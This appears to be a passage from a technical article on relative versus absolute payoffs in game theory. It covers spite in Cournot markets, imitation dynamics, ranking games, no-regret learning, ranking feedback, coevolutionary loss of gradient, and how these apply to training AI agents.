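| What each firm maximizes | Output each | Price | Profit each | Buyers' gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint profit | 3 | 6 | 18 | 18 | 54 |
| Absolute profit | 4 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Relative payoff | 6 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 72 |

When the firms switch from maximizing absolute profit to maximizing relative payoff, they lose 32 between them and buyers gain 40. The extra 8 comes from buyers who value the goods but would not pay a price of 4.

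### How population size matters

Schaffer found that spiteful behaviour is strongest in small populations. To see why, suppose N firms compete in pairs, so that each firm meets every other firm in a separate two-firm market. All of them produce x until one switches to x′. The deviator's average profit is π(x′, x), because all its rivals still produce x. Each of the others meets the deviator in only one of its N − 1 markets, so by the formulas in Neill (2004), in *Evolutionary stability for large populations*, its average profit is

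(N − 2)/(N − 1) · π(x, x) + 1/(N − 1) · π(x, x′).

Because the deviation doesn't affect π(x, x), the deviator's lead is greatest when it maximizes its own profit minus w times its rival's profit, where w = 1/(N − 1). The stable output in the Cournot example is 12/(3 − w).

| Firms in the population | Weight on a rival's profit | Output each | Price | Profit per market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
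| 3 | 0.5 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.5 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 4.15 | 3.69 | 15.3 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 4.01 | 3.97 | 15.9 |

With 100 firms, the outcome is almost the same as when firms are scored on absolute profit, because harming one rival barely changes the average profit of all 99 rivals.

If all n firms sell in one market, the gap closes for a different reason. Relative payoff drives the price to zero for any n, while the price under absolute profit is 12/(n + 1), which is 4 with two firms but only about 1.1 with ten. The outcomes converge because adding firms makes competition for absolute profit itself stronger.

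Neill shows that the effect persists in large populations when payoffs are exactly equal. Suppose two X players get 2 each when they meet. When an A player meets an X player, the A player gets 2 and the X player gets 0. Two A players get −1 each. A lone A player then averages 2, while every X player averages slightly less, however large the population is. The A players stay ahead until there are three of them. Three is a tiny share of a large population, but it can be enough for another strategy that does very well against A to invade. Exact ties like this are unusual in most games but common under rank payoff.

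### Imitating the most successful firm

Firms don't have to die out for selection to work, because they can also copy each other. Vega-Redondo (1997), in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, studied Cournot competition among firms that imitate success. The model has four main assumptions:

- The firms sell the same product, have identical costs and choose from the same finite list of outputs.
- Each firm can see every firm's latest output and profit.
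- A firm that revises its output copies whichever one earned the highest profit in the last period. Not every firm revises in every period.
- Occasionally, a firm tries an output at random instead.

As these random experiments become rarer, the share of time that all the firms spend at the competitive output approaches 100%. At this output, which is 6 units per firm in the example, price equals the cost of producing one more unit. Economists call the result Walrasian, after Léon Walras.

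The earlier numbers show why. If both firms produce 4 and one happens to try 6, it earns 12 while its rival earns 8. The rival copies it, and both earn nothing. If one then tries 3, its profit rises from 0 to 9, but it sees that its rival earned 18 by producing 6, so it goes back to 6. A single experiment is enough to reach the competitive output from any other common output, while leaving it takes at least two experiments at once. (Strictly, the example needs a small production cost. Without one, all outputs earn zero when the price is zero, and the firms could drift to outputs above 6.)

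*Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2001) extends the result to other games in which a player's payoff depends on its own action and on a total across all players. The main requirement is that a player who prefers a higher action to a lower one at a given total must still prefer it when the total is lower. One example is a shared fishing ground. If two boats fish for x and y hours and each catches 12 − x − y fish per hour, the calculation is the same as for the two firms. Each boat would catch 16 fish if both worked for 4 hours. Imitation instead leads each to fish for 6 hours and catch nothing, and here no buyers gain from the boats' loss.

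Contests for a prize also fit this pattern. In the two-player Tullock contest, players who maximize relative payoff each spend half the prize instead of a quarter, so together they spend its full value. If players must also pay to enter, *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* finds that they enter more often and try harder under finite-population stability than in a Nash equilibrium.

### Memory and unequal costs

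Vega-Redondo's firms forget what they earned before the latest period. *Cournot versus Walras in Dynamic Oligopolies with Memory* (Alós-Ferrer, 2001) lets them remember at least one earlier period and copy the most profitable output in memory. If both firms have been producing 4 and one tries 6, the best profit either can remember is the 16 each earned at 4, so the firm that tried 6 returns to 4. The competitive output also survives single experiments, as it does without memory. In the long run, firms can settle on any output from the Cournot level up to the competitive one. Absolute payoff matters again because firms compare current profits with past ones, although they still only imitate.

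The result also depends on identical costs. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2007), in *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, proved that if one firm has even a tiny advantage in fixed costs, every output level that the firms could share will occur some of the time in the long run, provided that they can change output in small enough steps. Suppose two firms produce 6 units each, and one gets an extra profit of 1 whatever it produces. If that firm cuts its output to 5.9, the price rises to 0.1, so it earns 0.59 + 1 = 1.59 and its rival earns 0.6. The rival copies the cut, mistaking a cost advantage for a better choice. In steps of 0.1, the two can move down to 1 unit each.

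Apesteguia and colleagues then tested this prediction on 45 people in groups of three, who played for 60 rounds. They didn't know how their payoffs depended on their choices, but they saw one another's actions and payoffs. The Nash output was 30 and the competitive output was 40. In some groups, one player received a bonus of 50 points each round, equivalent to a cost advantage. In computer simulations, this bonus raised imitators' profits by 35–38%, not counting the bonus itself.

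The bonus made no significant difference to the human players. Average output was 34.7 with it and 34.1 without it, and the most common choice was 40 in both cases. With only 15 groups, a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. The competitive pressure was clear, however, with profits about 40% below the Nash level. Apesteguia and colleagues also cite two earlier experiments in which people moved towards the Nash outcome when they had just enough information to find a best response, and towards fiercer competition when they could also see how their rivals were doing.

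People may not keep imitating. Friedman, Huck and colleagues found that participants in a similar game were initially drawn to imitation, but learning later changed their behaviour.

### When a relative-payoff game has a pure equilibrium

These results show that the path to a stable outcome can be fragile, but not whether such an outcome exists. On that question, relative payoff compares well with ranking games, whose pure equilibria are always weak. *Pure Strategy Equilibria in Symmetric Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2011) proved that a symmetric two-player zero-sum game has a pure equilibrium unless every action loses to some other action, as in rock-paper-scissors.

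A two-player symmetric zero-sum game has an equilibrium in pure strategies exactly when some action never loses. Two players who choose the same action each get 0. If that action never loses, neither can get more than 0 by switching, so they are in equilibrium. If every action loses to another, a player can always gain by switching away from a shared action. The players can't be in equilibrium with different actions x and y either. By symmetry, they could swap actions and still be in equilibrium. Equilibrium actions in a two-player zero-sum game are interchangeable, so both players choosing x would also be an equilibrium, which we have already ruled out.

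If two players have the same actions and payoffs, their relative-payoff game is always a symmetric zero-sum game. The theorem therefore covers all such games, and a finite-population stable strategy exists whenever some action never loses. The rock-paper-scissors pattern is impossible in several common cases:

- **There are only two actions.** If A beats B, B can't beat A. Build or Sabotage was therefore certain to have a pure equilibrium under relative payoff.
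- **Relative payoff has a single peak.** This means that we can arrange a finite set of actions in an order such that, against any given rival action, relative payoff rises to a peak and then falls.
- **The players' interaction affects both equally.** In the Cournot example, a firm's profit is x(12 − x) − xy. The shared term xy cancels when we subtract the rival's profit, which is why 6 is best against everything.

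But the pattern can't be ruled out in general, because every symmetric two-player zero-sum game is the relative-payoff game of some other game. If three policies beat one another in a cycle, a deviator can get ahead of any population that uses only one of them. Adding a fourth policy that beats all three would restore a pure equilibrium, though the other three would still form a cycle.

An equilibrium of this kind is strict if the action beats every alternative, as Sabotage does. The theorem depends on who is ahead, not the margin, so pure equilibria exist in the same games when two players are scored by rank, provided that outcomes are not random and tied players share the prize.

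### When relative and absolute payoff agree

A deviation can raise a player's absolute payoff without raising its relative payoff if its rivals gain at least as much, as when a Cournot firm cuts its output from 6 to 3. It can also lower the player's absolute payoff but raise its relative payoff if its rivals lose more, as when the firm raises its output from 4 to 6. If neither can happen, the symmetric pure equilibria are the same under relative and absolute payoff.

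Ania identified two kinds of game that meet this requirement. In a constant-sum game, a player can gain only if others lose. In a game with weak payoff externalities, a player who changes action affects their own payoff more than anyone else's.

Guse, Hehenkamp and Possajennikov (2008), in *On the Equivalence of Nash and Evolutionary Equilibrium in Finite Populations*, replaced the constant-sum condition with a looser one, under which a deviator's rivals must not gain if it gains and must not lose if it loses. Their proof requires either this condition or Ania's second condition to hold for each deviation from a symmetric Nash equilibrium, and for each profitable deviation from any other outcome in which all players act alike. The condition that holds can differ between deviations in the same game.

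Price competition meets these requirements when firms have the same constant unit cost and buyers choose the cheapest seller. If the shared price is above cost, a firm that undercuts it slightly takes the whole market and its rivals' profits fall to zero. A firm therefore gains by undercutting under both rules, and the price ends up equal to cost.

The two rules disagree in Cournot competition because, near the equilibrium, a firm can reduce its rival's profit while barely reducing its own. If one firm raises its output from 4 to 4.1, its profit falls by only 0.01, while its rival's falls by 0.4. Guse and colleagues proved that the two rules disagree in any game with smooth payoffs if a small change from an isolated equilibrium has this kind of effect on rivals, provided the equilibrium is not at the limits of players' actions.

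Ania also examined games in which copying the most successful player never harms the player who copies. Every finite-population stable strategy is then a Nash equilibrium strategy, but some Nash equilibria fail Schaffer's condition. The joint project is one example, and price competition between two firms whose unit costs rise with output is another. If demand is 10 − p and producing q units costs q²/2, any shared price from 2 to about 4.29 is a Nash equilibrium. Only 3.33 is finite-population stable, so selection rules out both the zero-profit equilibrium at 2 and the most profitable one at about 4.29. At a price below 3.33, a firm could raise its price, sell nothing and leave its rival to serve the whole market at a loss. At a price above 3.33, it could undercut its rival slightly and still make a profit.

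### Local comparisons in large populations

Spite can also spread in large populations if success depends on who earns more in each encounter. *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation* (Morgan and Steiglitz, 2003) models an infinite population whose members meet in pairs. After an encounter, the member with the lower payoff may switch to the other's type.

They apply the model to the Hawk-Dove game, in which two animals compete for a resource worth 1. Two Doves share it, a Hawk takes everything from a Dove, and two Hawks fight and get −1/2 each on average. In the standard model, which compares each type's average payoff across the population, half the animals end up as Hawks and the average payoff is 1/4. If payoffs are compared only within each encounter, a Hawk always beats a Dove, so Hawks take over completely and the average payoff falls to −1/2.

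Selection can depend partly on population averages and partly on single encounters. If encounters have a weight of α, animals behave as if they maximized their own payoff minus α times their opponent's. Morgan and Steiglitz simulated 1,000 animals with a resource worth 0.4 and a fighting cost of 0.6. The number of Hawks settled at about 667 when α was 0, 815 when it was 0.1, and 1,000 when it was 0.2. A weight of 0.1 has the same effect on incentives as Schaffer's condition in a population of 11, where 1/(N − 1) is also 0.1. A training method that kept the winner of each match and replaced the loser would compare agents only with their opponents, however many agents it trained.

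### When concern for others backfires

If spite can leave every player worse off, we might expect concern for others to leave every player better off. Suppose each player maximizes its own payoff plus r times the other players' payoffs. With two players, r = −1 gives relative payoff, r = 0 gives absolute payoff and r = 1 gives the joint total. In the Cournot example, each firm produces 12/(3 + r), so raising r from −1 to 1 steadily increases each firm's profit from 0 to 18.

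Milchtaich (2012), in *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*, proved that the effect of players' concern for each other, r, on their payoffs depends on whether the equilibrium is stable. If a gradual increase in r moves the players through a series of stable equilibria, their payoffs can't fall. If the equilibria are definitely unstable, payoffs fall as r increases.

Suppose each of two firms has a best output of 0.5y + 1.5 when its rival produces y. In equilibrium, both produce 3 units. If concern for the rival lowers each firm's best output by 0.1, the equilibrium falls to 2.8. Now suppose the best output is 2y − 3, which also gives an equilibrium at 3. Lowering it by 0.1 raises the equilibrium to 3.1, so both firms produce more even though each wants to produce less at any given rival output. This equilibrium is unstable because a firm responds to a small change in its rival's output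 with a change twice as large. Milchtaich gives an example of a Cournot market with one equilibrium of each kind, in which a little concern raises profits at the stable equilibrium and lowers them at the unstable one.

Players who adjust towards their best responses would tend to move away from an unstable equilibrium, so the perverse case is less likely in practice. But Milchtaich's result uses a particular definition of stability. He shows that concern for others can still make everyone worse off even when the equilibrium is stable under the replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution in which more successful strategies spread.

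This theorem covers only the players' payoffs. In the original Cournot example, where concern does raise profits, firms that move from r = 0 to r = 1 each earn 18 instead of 16, but the price rises from 4 to 6 and buyers lose 14.

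## What learning agents do under rank scoring

Firms that copy the most profitable firm learn by watching one another, but an AI agent in training usually learns from its own results. It becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well and less likely to repeat those that scored badly. If every agent learns this way and only rank counts, play may never settle, or where it settles may depend on where it started.

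### Regret and learning rules

An agent's regret is the total payoff it would have got by playing its best single action in every round, minus the total it got. If an agent wins 45 rounds out of 100, and its best single action would have won 60 against the same play by its opponents, its regret is 15. A learning rule is no-regret if average regret per round shrinks to zero however the others play. An agent can have low regret and still do badly, since an agent that loses every round has zero regret if every other action would also have lost every round.

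The best-known family of no-regret rules is follow-the-regularized-leader. For each action, the agent keeps a running total of what that action would have earned so far. It then chooses the mix of actions x that maximizes

(total score of x) − h(x),

where h is a penalty that is smallest when the agent mixes evenly. Without the penalty, the agent would always play the current leader, and an opponent could exploit that. With the most common penalty, based on entropy, an action's probability is proportional to e raised to its total score. An action that is 2 points ahead of its only alternative then has a probability of 88%.

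If the agent updates continuously instead of in separate rounds, the entropy version becomes the replicator dynamics from evolutionary theory. The probability p of an action changes at the rate

p × (the action's payoff − the agent's average payoff).

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) prove in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* that an agent's total regret in continuous time never exceeds a constant. With two actions and the entropy penalty, the constant is about 0.69, so average regret is below 0.007 after 100 units of time. When agents play in separate rounds, average regret shrinks more slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds.

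These rules assume that an agent has a short list of actions and, in their basic form, that it can tell what every action would have earned. Training a neural network meets neither condition, so the theorems suggest what can go wrong but don't predict how any particular system will behave.

### Average play can settle while current play cycles

In matching pennies, two agents each choose heads or tails. Agent 1 wins if the choices match and agent 2 wins if they don't. This is a two-player ranking game, and its only equilibrium is for both to choose heads half the time.

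Let p and q be the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 play heads. Under the replicator dynamics, p rises when q is above 1/2, and q falls when p is above 1/2. The product p(1 − p)q(1 − q) stays constant. Its highest value, 1/16, is at the equilibrium, so agents that start anywhere else circle the equilibrium without reaching it. The table shows one lap, starting with agent 1 playing heads 80% of the time.

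| Point on the lap | Agent 1 plays heads | Agent 2 plays heads |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 50% |
| A quarter of the way | 50% | 20% |
| Halfway | 20% | 50% |
| Three quarters of the way | 50% | 80% |
| Finish | 80% | 50% |

Agent 1's win rate swings between 40% and 60% during each lap, but each agent plays heads exactly half the time on average. The logarithm of agent 1's odds of playing heads grows at the rate 2q − 1. Those odds are the same at the start and end of a lap, so q must average 1/2. By the same reasoning, p also averages 1/2.

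The agents' average play looks like the equilibrium, but stopping training at a particular moment could produce an agent that plays heads 80% of the time and is easy to beat. Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that in any two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses every action, almost all play returns again and again to near its starting point, whichever penalty each agent uses. The problem can be worse when agents learn in separate rounds. *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work proving that play then moves away from the equilibrium.

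With three or more players, no-regret learning guarantees less, even about average play. If all players use no-regret rules, their average joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. These are like correlated equilibria, except that each player must decide whether to obey the mediator before hearing its recommendation. This requirement is so weak that a coarse correlated equilibrium can consist entirely of strictly dominated actions, as Flokas and colleagues point out.

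### Why no single point attracts play in a ranking game

An attracting point is one that nearby play stays close to and eventually reaches. If training had such a point, a small disturbance wouldn't matter, because learning would undo it. Ranking games appear to have none:

1. Under the replicator dynamics and similar rules, only a strict equilibrium can be an attracting point.
2. A ranking game without ties or costs has no strict equilibrium, because the last-ranked player can always switch without doing worse.
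3. So no single point attracts nearby play.

The conclusion is an inference from two separate literatures, one on learning and one on ranking games, and combining them takes some care.

Flokas and colleagues establish the first premise for equilibria in which players randomize. If many copies of the learning process start with slightly different running totals, those totals form a cloud. Learning can stretch and bend the cloud, but they prove that its volume never changes. The cloud therefore can't shrink to a point, so it can't converge to a mix in which every action has a positive probability. If players have already dropped some actions, the same argument applies to the ones that remain. The argument doesn't rule out convergence to pure outcomes, because the totals can grow without limit while the probabilities barely change. For example, an action's probability stays close to 100% as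 its lead rises from 10 points to 1,000.

Flokas and colleagues assume that every equilibrium is quasi-strict, but no pure equilibrium of a ranking game is, which leaves a gap for pure equilibria. *What Preferences Can—and Cannot—Predict in Multi-Agent Online Learning* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) fills most of this gap. It proves that a pure outcome is an attractor of the replicator dynamics if and only if every player would lose by switching, and the proof allows players to be indifferent.

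When everyone else plays the equilibrium exactly, the last-ranked player gets 0 from every action. No action does better than the others, so the player's mix of actions never changes. If it starts by using the wrong action 1% of the time, it will do so forever.

Such a start is a special case because the other players have already dropped every alternative. In their corresponding result for starts where every action has positive probability, Abbadi and colleagues assume that no player is ever indifferent. This assumption is the weakest part of the argument, since indifference is very common in ranking games.

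Build or Sabotage shows what can happen from such starts. Suppose again that a fixed rule awards every tie to agent 1. Let s₁ and s₂ be the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 sabotage. Agent 1 gains from sabotage only when agent 2 sabotages, and agent 2 gains only when agent 1 builds. Under the replicator dynamics, s₁(1 − s₂) stays constant while s₁ climbs to 1, so agent 2's probability of building, 1 − s₂, ends at the starting value of s₁(1 − s₂).

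| Agent 1 sabotages at the start | Agent 2 sabotages at the start | Agent 2 sabotages at the end | Combined absolute score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 91% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 4.0 |
| 90% | 10% | 19% | 8.5 |

Play settles in every row even without an attracting point, but learning doesn't select the outcome. Agent 1 always ends up sabotaging and winning. From then on, nothing agent 2 does affects its own payoff, so it keeps whatever behavior it had at that point. That behavior still makes a threefold difference to the absolute scores.

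This fits a theorem of Mertikopoulos and colleagues about two-player zero-sum games in which no equilibrium uses every action. Players gradually drop the actions that appear in no equilibrium, then either keep shifting among the remaining actions or settle. Play is certain to settle at a single point only if the game has a single equilibrium and that equilibrium is pure. A two-player ranking game can't meet that condition if the loser has a second action, because the loser could also randomize in equilibrium.

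### A circuit through every outcome

A set of outcomes can attract play even if no single outcome in it does. For example, if one player has an action that always ranks it first and another action that never does, that player learns to choose the winning action, while the other players may do anything.

In the show of hands, the replicator dynamics have no attractor smaller than the whole range of possible play. Abbadi and colleagues draw an arrow from one pure outcome to another if a single player can make the change without doing worse. They prove that a game has no smaller attractor if every outcome can be reached from every other by following the arrows. The table shows that the show of hands meets this condition, with a circuit that starts at the game's only pure equilibrium and passes through all eight outcomes.

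| Hands raised | Winner | Next move | Effect on the player who moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | Alice | Bob lowers | None |
| None | Charlie | Alice raises | Wins |
| Alice | Alice | Bob raises | Wins |
| Alice and Bob | Bob | Charlie raises | None |
| All three | Alice | Bob lowers | Wins |
| Alice and Charlie | Bob | Alice lowers | Wins |
| Charlie | Alice | Bob raises | Wins |
| Bob and Charlie | Bob | Charlie lowers | None |

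Three of the eight moves bring the mover no gain. Without them, play could stay at the equilibrium, and it may settle near it. Suppose Alice always keeps her hand down, while Bob starts by raising his 90% of the time and Charlie 5%. Under the replicator dynamics, Charlie stops raising his hand and Bob ends up raising his about 95% of the time. Alice has no reason to change, because she wins whenever exactly one of the others raises a hand. But Bob has no incentive to go all the way to 100%. A series of small disturbances could push him below 50%, and Alice would then do better to raise her own hand.

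### Ties, costs, win rates and mistakes

The argument depends on there being a last-ranked player with nothing to lose, so changes to the rules can overturn it.

**Shared ties.** If the agents in Build or Sabotage share ties, both sabotaging is a strict equilibrium, and play converges to it from any start where both agents sometimes sabotage. An agent that starts by sabotaging 1% of the time does so more than 99% of the time after about 18 units of time. *Survival of the strictest* proves that strict equilibria still attract nearby play with high probability when agents receive noisy payoffs or see only the payoff of the action they took, provided they explore and adjust at suitable rates. Rank scoring can therefore make learning converge very reliably, in this case to the worst joint outcome.

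In the contest between a strong and a weak player where trying hard costs half the prize, the replicator equations are the same as in matching pennies but run at half speed, so the players cycle forever. But play settles if the strong player would win even by coasting, because it is then a strict equilibrium for both players to coast.

**Win rates.** If the results form a strict order, scoring by win rate changes nothing, because the last-ranked player still gets 0. But pairwise results needn't form an order. Suppose that when three agents all make an effort, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and that an agent making no effort loses to both of the others. When all three make an effort, each has a win rate of 1/2 and would fall to 0 by making no effort, so this is a strict equilibrium. Learning agents can also cycle when scored by win rate. Mertikopoulos and colleagues extend their result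 to networks of two-player constant-sum games, which cover win-rate scoring if each pair's result depends only on that pair's actions.

**Mistakes.** If ties go to agent 1 again, but each agent takes the opposite of its intended action 1% of the time, agent 1 occasionally builds by mistake, and agent 2 can sometimes win by sabotaging. Both agents now have a strict incentive to sabotage, so both sabotaging becomes an attracting point, and the equilibrium in which agent 2 builds disappears. But once agent 1 always intends to sabotage, sabotage is worth only about 0.01 to agent 2, compared with 0.5 when ties are shared. Such a small incentive makes learning slow, and training may end before agent 2 learns to sabotage.

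Randomness can also stop the cycling in matching pennies. If something constantly pulls each agent towards an even mix, p(1 − p)q(1 − q) rises to its maximum and the agents spiral inward to the equilibrium. This doesn't contradict Flokas and colleagues, since the rules they study don't include this pull. Their penalty also favours mixing, but it matters less as the running totals grow.

A designer who wants training to settle can therefore add steady exploration, split rewards between tied agents, or let chance affect the results, though none of these guarantees that the agents will settle on something useful.

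### What preferences can and can't predict

An analyst may know how a player orders the outcomes but not how much it prefers one to another. Abbadi and colleagues study to what extent the order alone predicts what players learn to do.

Knowing which outcomes each player prefers, but not by how much, is sometimes enough to predict where learning leads. Suppose each player is limited to some of its actions. The resulting set of outcomes attracts play under the replicator dynamics if and only if every switch that would take a player outside the set makes that player worse off, by however little. Abbadi and colleagues also consider games in which nobody is ever indifferent and some series of profitable switches leads from every outcome to a pure equilibrium. In these games, the smallest attractors are exactly the strict equilibria. They cite a proof that nearly all games with many players, few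 actions each and at least one pure equilibrium are of this kind. The result about attractors therefore applies to typical large games with a pure equilibrium, but not to ranking games, where indifference is unavoidable.

For other sets, the players' order of preference may not be enough to determine where learning leads. Abbadi and colleagues construct a three-player game with a set of outcomes where no player would leave the set from any pure outcome in it. Play still leaves the set under learning, because one player gains by leaving when the other two randomize. Preferences between pure outcomes don't determine what a player will do in that case. In another example, they change one payoff without changing any player's order of preference, and play ends up in a different region.

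The value of second place can matter in the same way. A learner choosing between a certain second place and an even gamble on first or last will learn to gamble if it values second place at 0.3, and to take second place if it values it at 0.7, even though the places are ranked the same in both cases. A designer who converts ranks into rewards has to pick these values, and the choice can change what the agents learn.

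Abbadi and colleagues offer a test that does use the payoff values. It compares an outcome inside a set with one outside it, adding up what each player would gain by switching alone from the inside outcome to its part of the outside one. If the total is negative for every such pair, the set attracts play. In Build or Sabotage with shared ties, the outcome where both agents sabotage passes, because the total is −1 when the outside outcome has both building and −1/2 when it has only one building. The test takes a manageable amount of computation if the whole payoff table is available, but a set can fail it and still attract play.

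A slightly weaker version applies to a three-player game by Jordan that resembles a single-loser game. In six of its eight outcomes, one player loses and the other two win. In the other two outcomes everyone loses, so it isn't quite a ranking game. When there is a single loser, that player can always escape by switching actions, which makes someone else the loser, and after six switches play returns to where it began. The cycle as a whole attracts nearby play, but no single point on it does.

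### Learning from a ranking of one's own actions

So far, agents have learned from numerical payoffs, even if those payoffs came from a ranking of the players. Learning is a different problem when an agent is told only which of its own actions did better, without any numbers. For example, a chatbot company might ask a user to rank several draft answers. No rival is involved, and the user's satisfaction with each draft needn't depend on how any other system performs. An agent can therefore face this problem without being scored by rank, or be scored by rank without facing this problem.

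Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback*, study when an agent that sees only rankings of its actions can still achieve low regret. In their model the rankings are noisy. If two actions' utilities differ by d, the better one ranks first with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d/τ)), where τ sets the amount of noise. Rankings may reflect the actions' current utility, as they would with a stream of one-time customers, or their average utility so far, as they would with a regular customer who has a good memory.

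Low regret can be impossible when actions are ranked by current utility. Suppose the rankings are free of noise and put action A ahead in a random third of rounds and action B ahead in the rest. In one case, A wins by 1 point when it is ahead and B by only 0.1, so A is better overall. In another, A wins by 0.1 and B by 1, so B is much better. The agent sees the same rankings in both cases, so whatever it does, in one of them it will average at least about 0.19 points a round less than the better action would, however long it plays. Liu and colleagues prove that regret can keep growing in proportion to the number of rounds whenever τ is at most 0.1, given utilities between −1 and 1.

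A moderate amount of noise helps an agent estimate how much better one action is than another, because the order reverses more often when the gap is small. If τ is 1, an action that is better by 1 point comes first 73% of the time, and one that is better by 0.1 points comes first only 52% of the time. The order reveals little about the size of the gap when there is almost no noise, because the better action nearly always comes first, or when there is too much, because every order is about equally likely.

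Liu and colleagues' algorithms use this idea. They estimate utilities from recent rankings and pass the estimates to an ordinary no-regret rule. A longer window of rankings averages out more noise but includes more outdated information. The table gives the conditions under which average regret shrinks to zero for a fixed amount of noise. "Total change" is the sum of the changes in the actions' utilities over T rounds.

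| Ranking reflects | Agent sees a ranking of | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Current utility | All actions | Total change grows more slowly than T |
| Current utility | Only the actions it proposed | Total change grows more slowly than T |
| Average utility | All actions | None |
| Average utility | Only the actions it proposed | Total change grows more slowly than T^(1/3) |

Rankings by average utility can work without a limit on change because an average over many rounds can't move quickly. But regret can still grow almost in proportion to the number of rounds if τ is small enough, meaning the rankings have too little noise. This threshold for τ is higher when the agent sees only the actions it proposed.

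If every player in a game uses these algorithms, their average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. Each player must change its strategy slowly, which also keeps the other players' utilities from changing quickly. Coarse correlated equilibrium is a weak condition, and the result applies only to average play, so the players' strategies could keep cycling.

Liu and colleagues also simulated a service that learns which of four language models to use for a particular user. Average regret fell over time, and the service soon did nearly as well as if it had always used the best single model. An automated scoring model stood in for the user, so the simulation shows that the algorithm works when preferences fit its assumptions, but it doesn't test whether people's rankings fit them. In other simulations with 10 actions and 10 million rounds, the algorithm for average-utility rankings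 handled faster changes than the theorem allows.

### When relative scores hide decline

All these learners improve by the measure they are given. If that measure is relative, a whole group can get better or worse at the task while its scores stay the same.

Researchers encountered this problem in coevolution, a method in which computer programs compete and the winners produce slightly altered copies of themselves. Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, built three games simple enough to show what was going wrong. Each agent consists of one or two numbers, and higher numbers are better. Selection depends only on wins and losses, but the experimenters can also read the numbers, which gives them an external measure of ability. *Codynamic Fitness Landscapes of Coevolutionary Minimal Substrates* (2014) uses "subjective fitness" for the score that drives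 selection and "objective fitness" for the external measure.

In the simplest game, each agent is a single number and the higher number wins. The agents' average win rate against one another stays at 50% whether they all improve from about 40 to about 90 or all fall from 90 to 40.

Selection should prevent such a fall, because higher numbers win more often, but it can fail when two populations compete and one gets too far ahead. Suppose every agent in one population is between 60 and 65 and every agent in the other is between 70 and 75. An agent in the weaker population that improves from 60 to 69 still loses every match, as do all the others, so selection can't favour it. Selection can't distinguish between agents in the stronger population either, because they all win every match. The scores no longer show which changes are improvements, a problem called loss of gradient.

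Random drift then replaces selection, and it may make agents worse more often than better. For example, if an agent's number is the count of ones in a string of 100 binary digits, flipping a random digit makes an agent at 70 worse 70% of the time. Both populations can decline until they overlap again and selection resumes.

Watson and Pollack's other two games give each agent two numbers, which we can think of as two skills. In one of these games, the skill on which two agents differ most decides the match. The agent with the higher total therefore wins, so no cycle is possible, but selection can still focus too narrowly. For example, an agent at (60, 50) beats a rival at (30, 50) and loses to one at (80, 50). If its second skill falls to 35, both results stay the same, because the first skill still decides both matches. As long as agents differ mainly in their first skill, the second can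 decline with little effect on anyone's win rate.

In the remaining game, the skill on which two agents differ least decides the match. Now cycles are possible, and so is a steady decline in which every new agent beats the one before it:

| Agent | First skill | Second skill | Total | Result against the previous agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 50 | 90 | – |
| 2 | 45 | 20 | 65 | Wins on the first skill |
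| 3 | 20 | 25 | 45 | Wins on the second skill |
| 4 | 25 | 5 | 30 | Wins on the first skill |

Watson and Pollack found that cycles of superiority like these can make a population go back and forth without lasting progress. They also found that the same failure can occur without cycles, when the score that drives selection differs from external ability or when several skills are involved. Checking that a game has no rock-paper-scissors pattern is therefore not enough to rule out this failure.

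A developer who recorded only results against the latest opponent would see three improvements in a row in the table. A match between agents 1 and 4 would reveal the problem, because agent 1 wins it. This is one reason to keep earlier agents as opponents, as league training does. But results against old opponents are still relative, and they can't reveal the loss of a skill that none of those opponents tests. The developer needs a test with an absolute score to detect that loss.

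## When agents' objectives are unknown or changing

An agent's scoring rule turns its results into a score, the selection criterion determines which agents survive or how training changes them, and the agent's objective is what it actually pursues. If a developer stops rewarding wins and starts using an absolute test, the agent is scored differently, but it may go on pursuing whatever it learned to pursue before.

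The score, the selection criterion and the firms' objectives all differ in Vega-Redondo's model of firms that imitate success. A firm's score is its profit, which is absolute, but the selection criterion is relative because firms copy whichever of them earned the most. No firm aims to beat the others, but they end up producing as much as they would if every firm had that aim.

Language models can learn under a similar mixture of absolute and relative scoring. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, a model writes several answers to the same question and a grader scores each one. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, then makes the above-average answers more likely and the others less likely. If the grader only checks whether an answer is correct, the score is absolute, but the update depends on how each answer compares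 with the rest of its group. The answers can't affect one another's scores, so subtracting the average doesn't change which answer is best, and it doesn't give the model an objective of beating others.

In the behavioral selection model of training from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, a way of thinking spreads to the extent that it causes behaviour that gets it selected, and ways of thinking that were more likely at the start have an advantage. Several objectives can cause the same winning behaviour, so we can't infer an agent's objective from the criterion used to select it.

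### Which results depend on objectives

The theory's main results differ in how much we need to know about what the players want.

| Result | Whose objectives we need to know | What has to stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| An action is dominant | The player's own | The player's own payoffs |
| A player's security level | The player's own | The player's own payoffs |
| Every pure equilibrium of a ranking game is weak | Everyone's | Everyone's payoffs |
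| A predicted Nash or correlated equilibrium | Everyone's | Everyone's payoffs |
| A strategy is stable when agents copy the top scorer | Nobody's | The absolute scores |
| A no-regret rule has low average regret | Nobody's | Nothing |
| Average play of no-regret learners approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium | Nobody's | Everyone's payoffs |

The low-regret guarantee is the least demanding because it holds however the other agents play, even if they change their objectives every round. But if payoffs keep changing, the set of coarse correlated equilibria changes too, so average play has no fixed set to approach.

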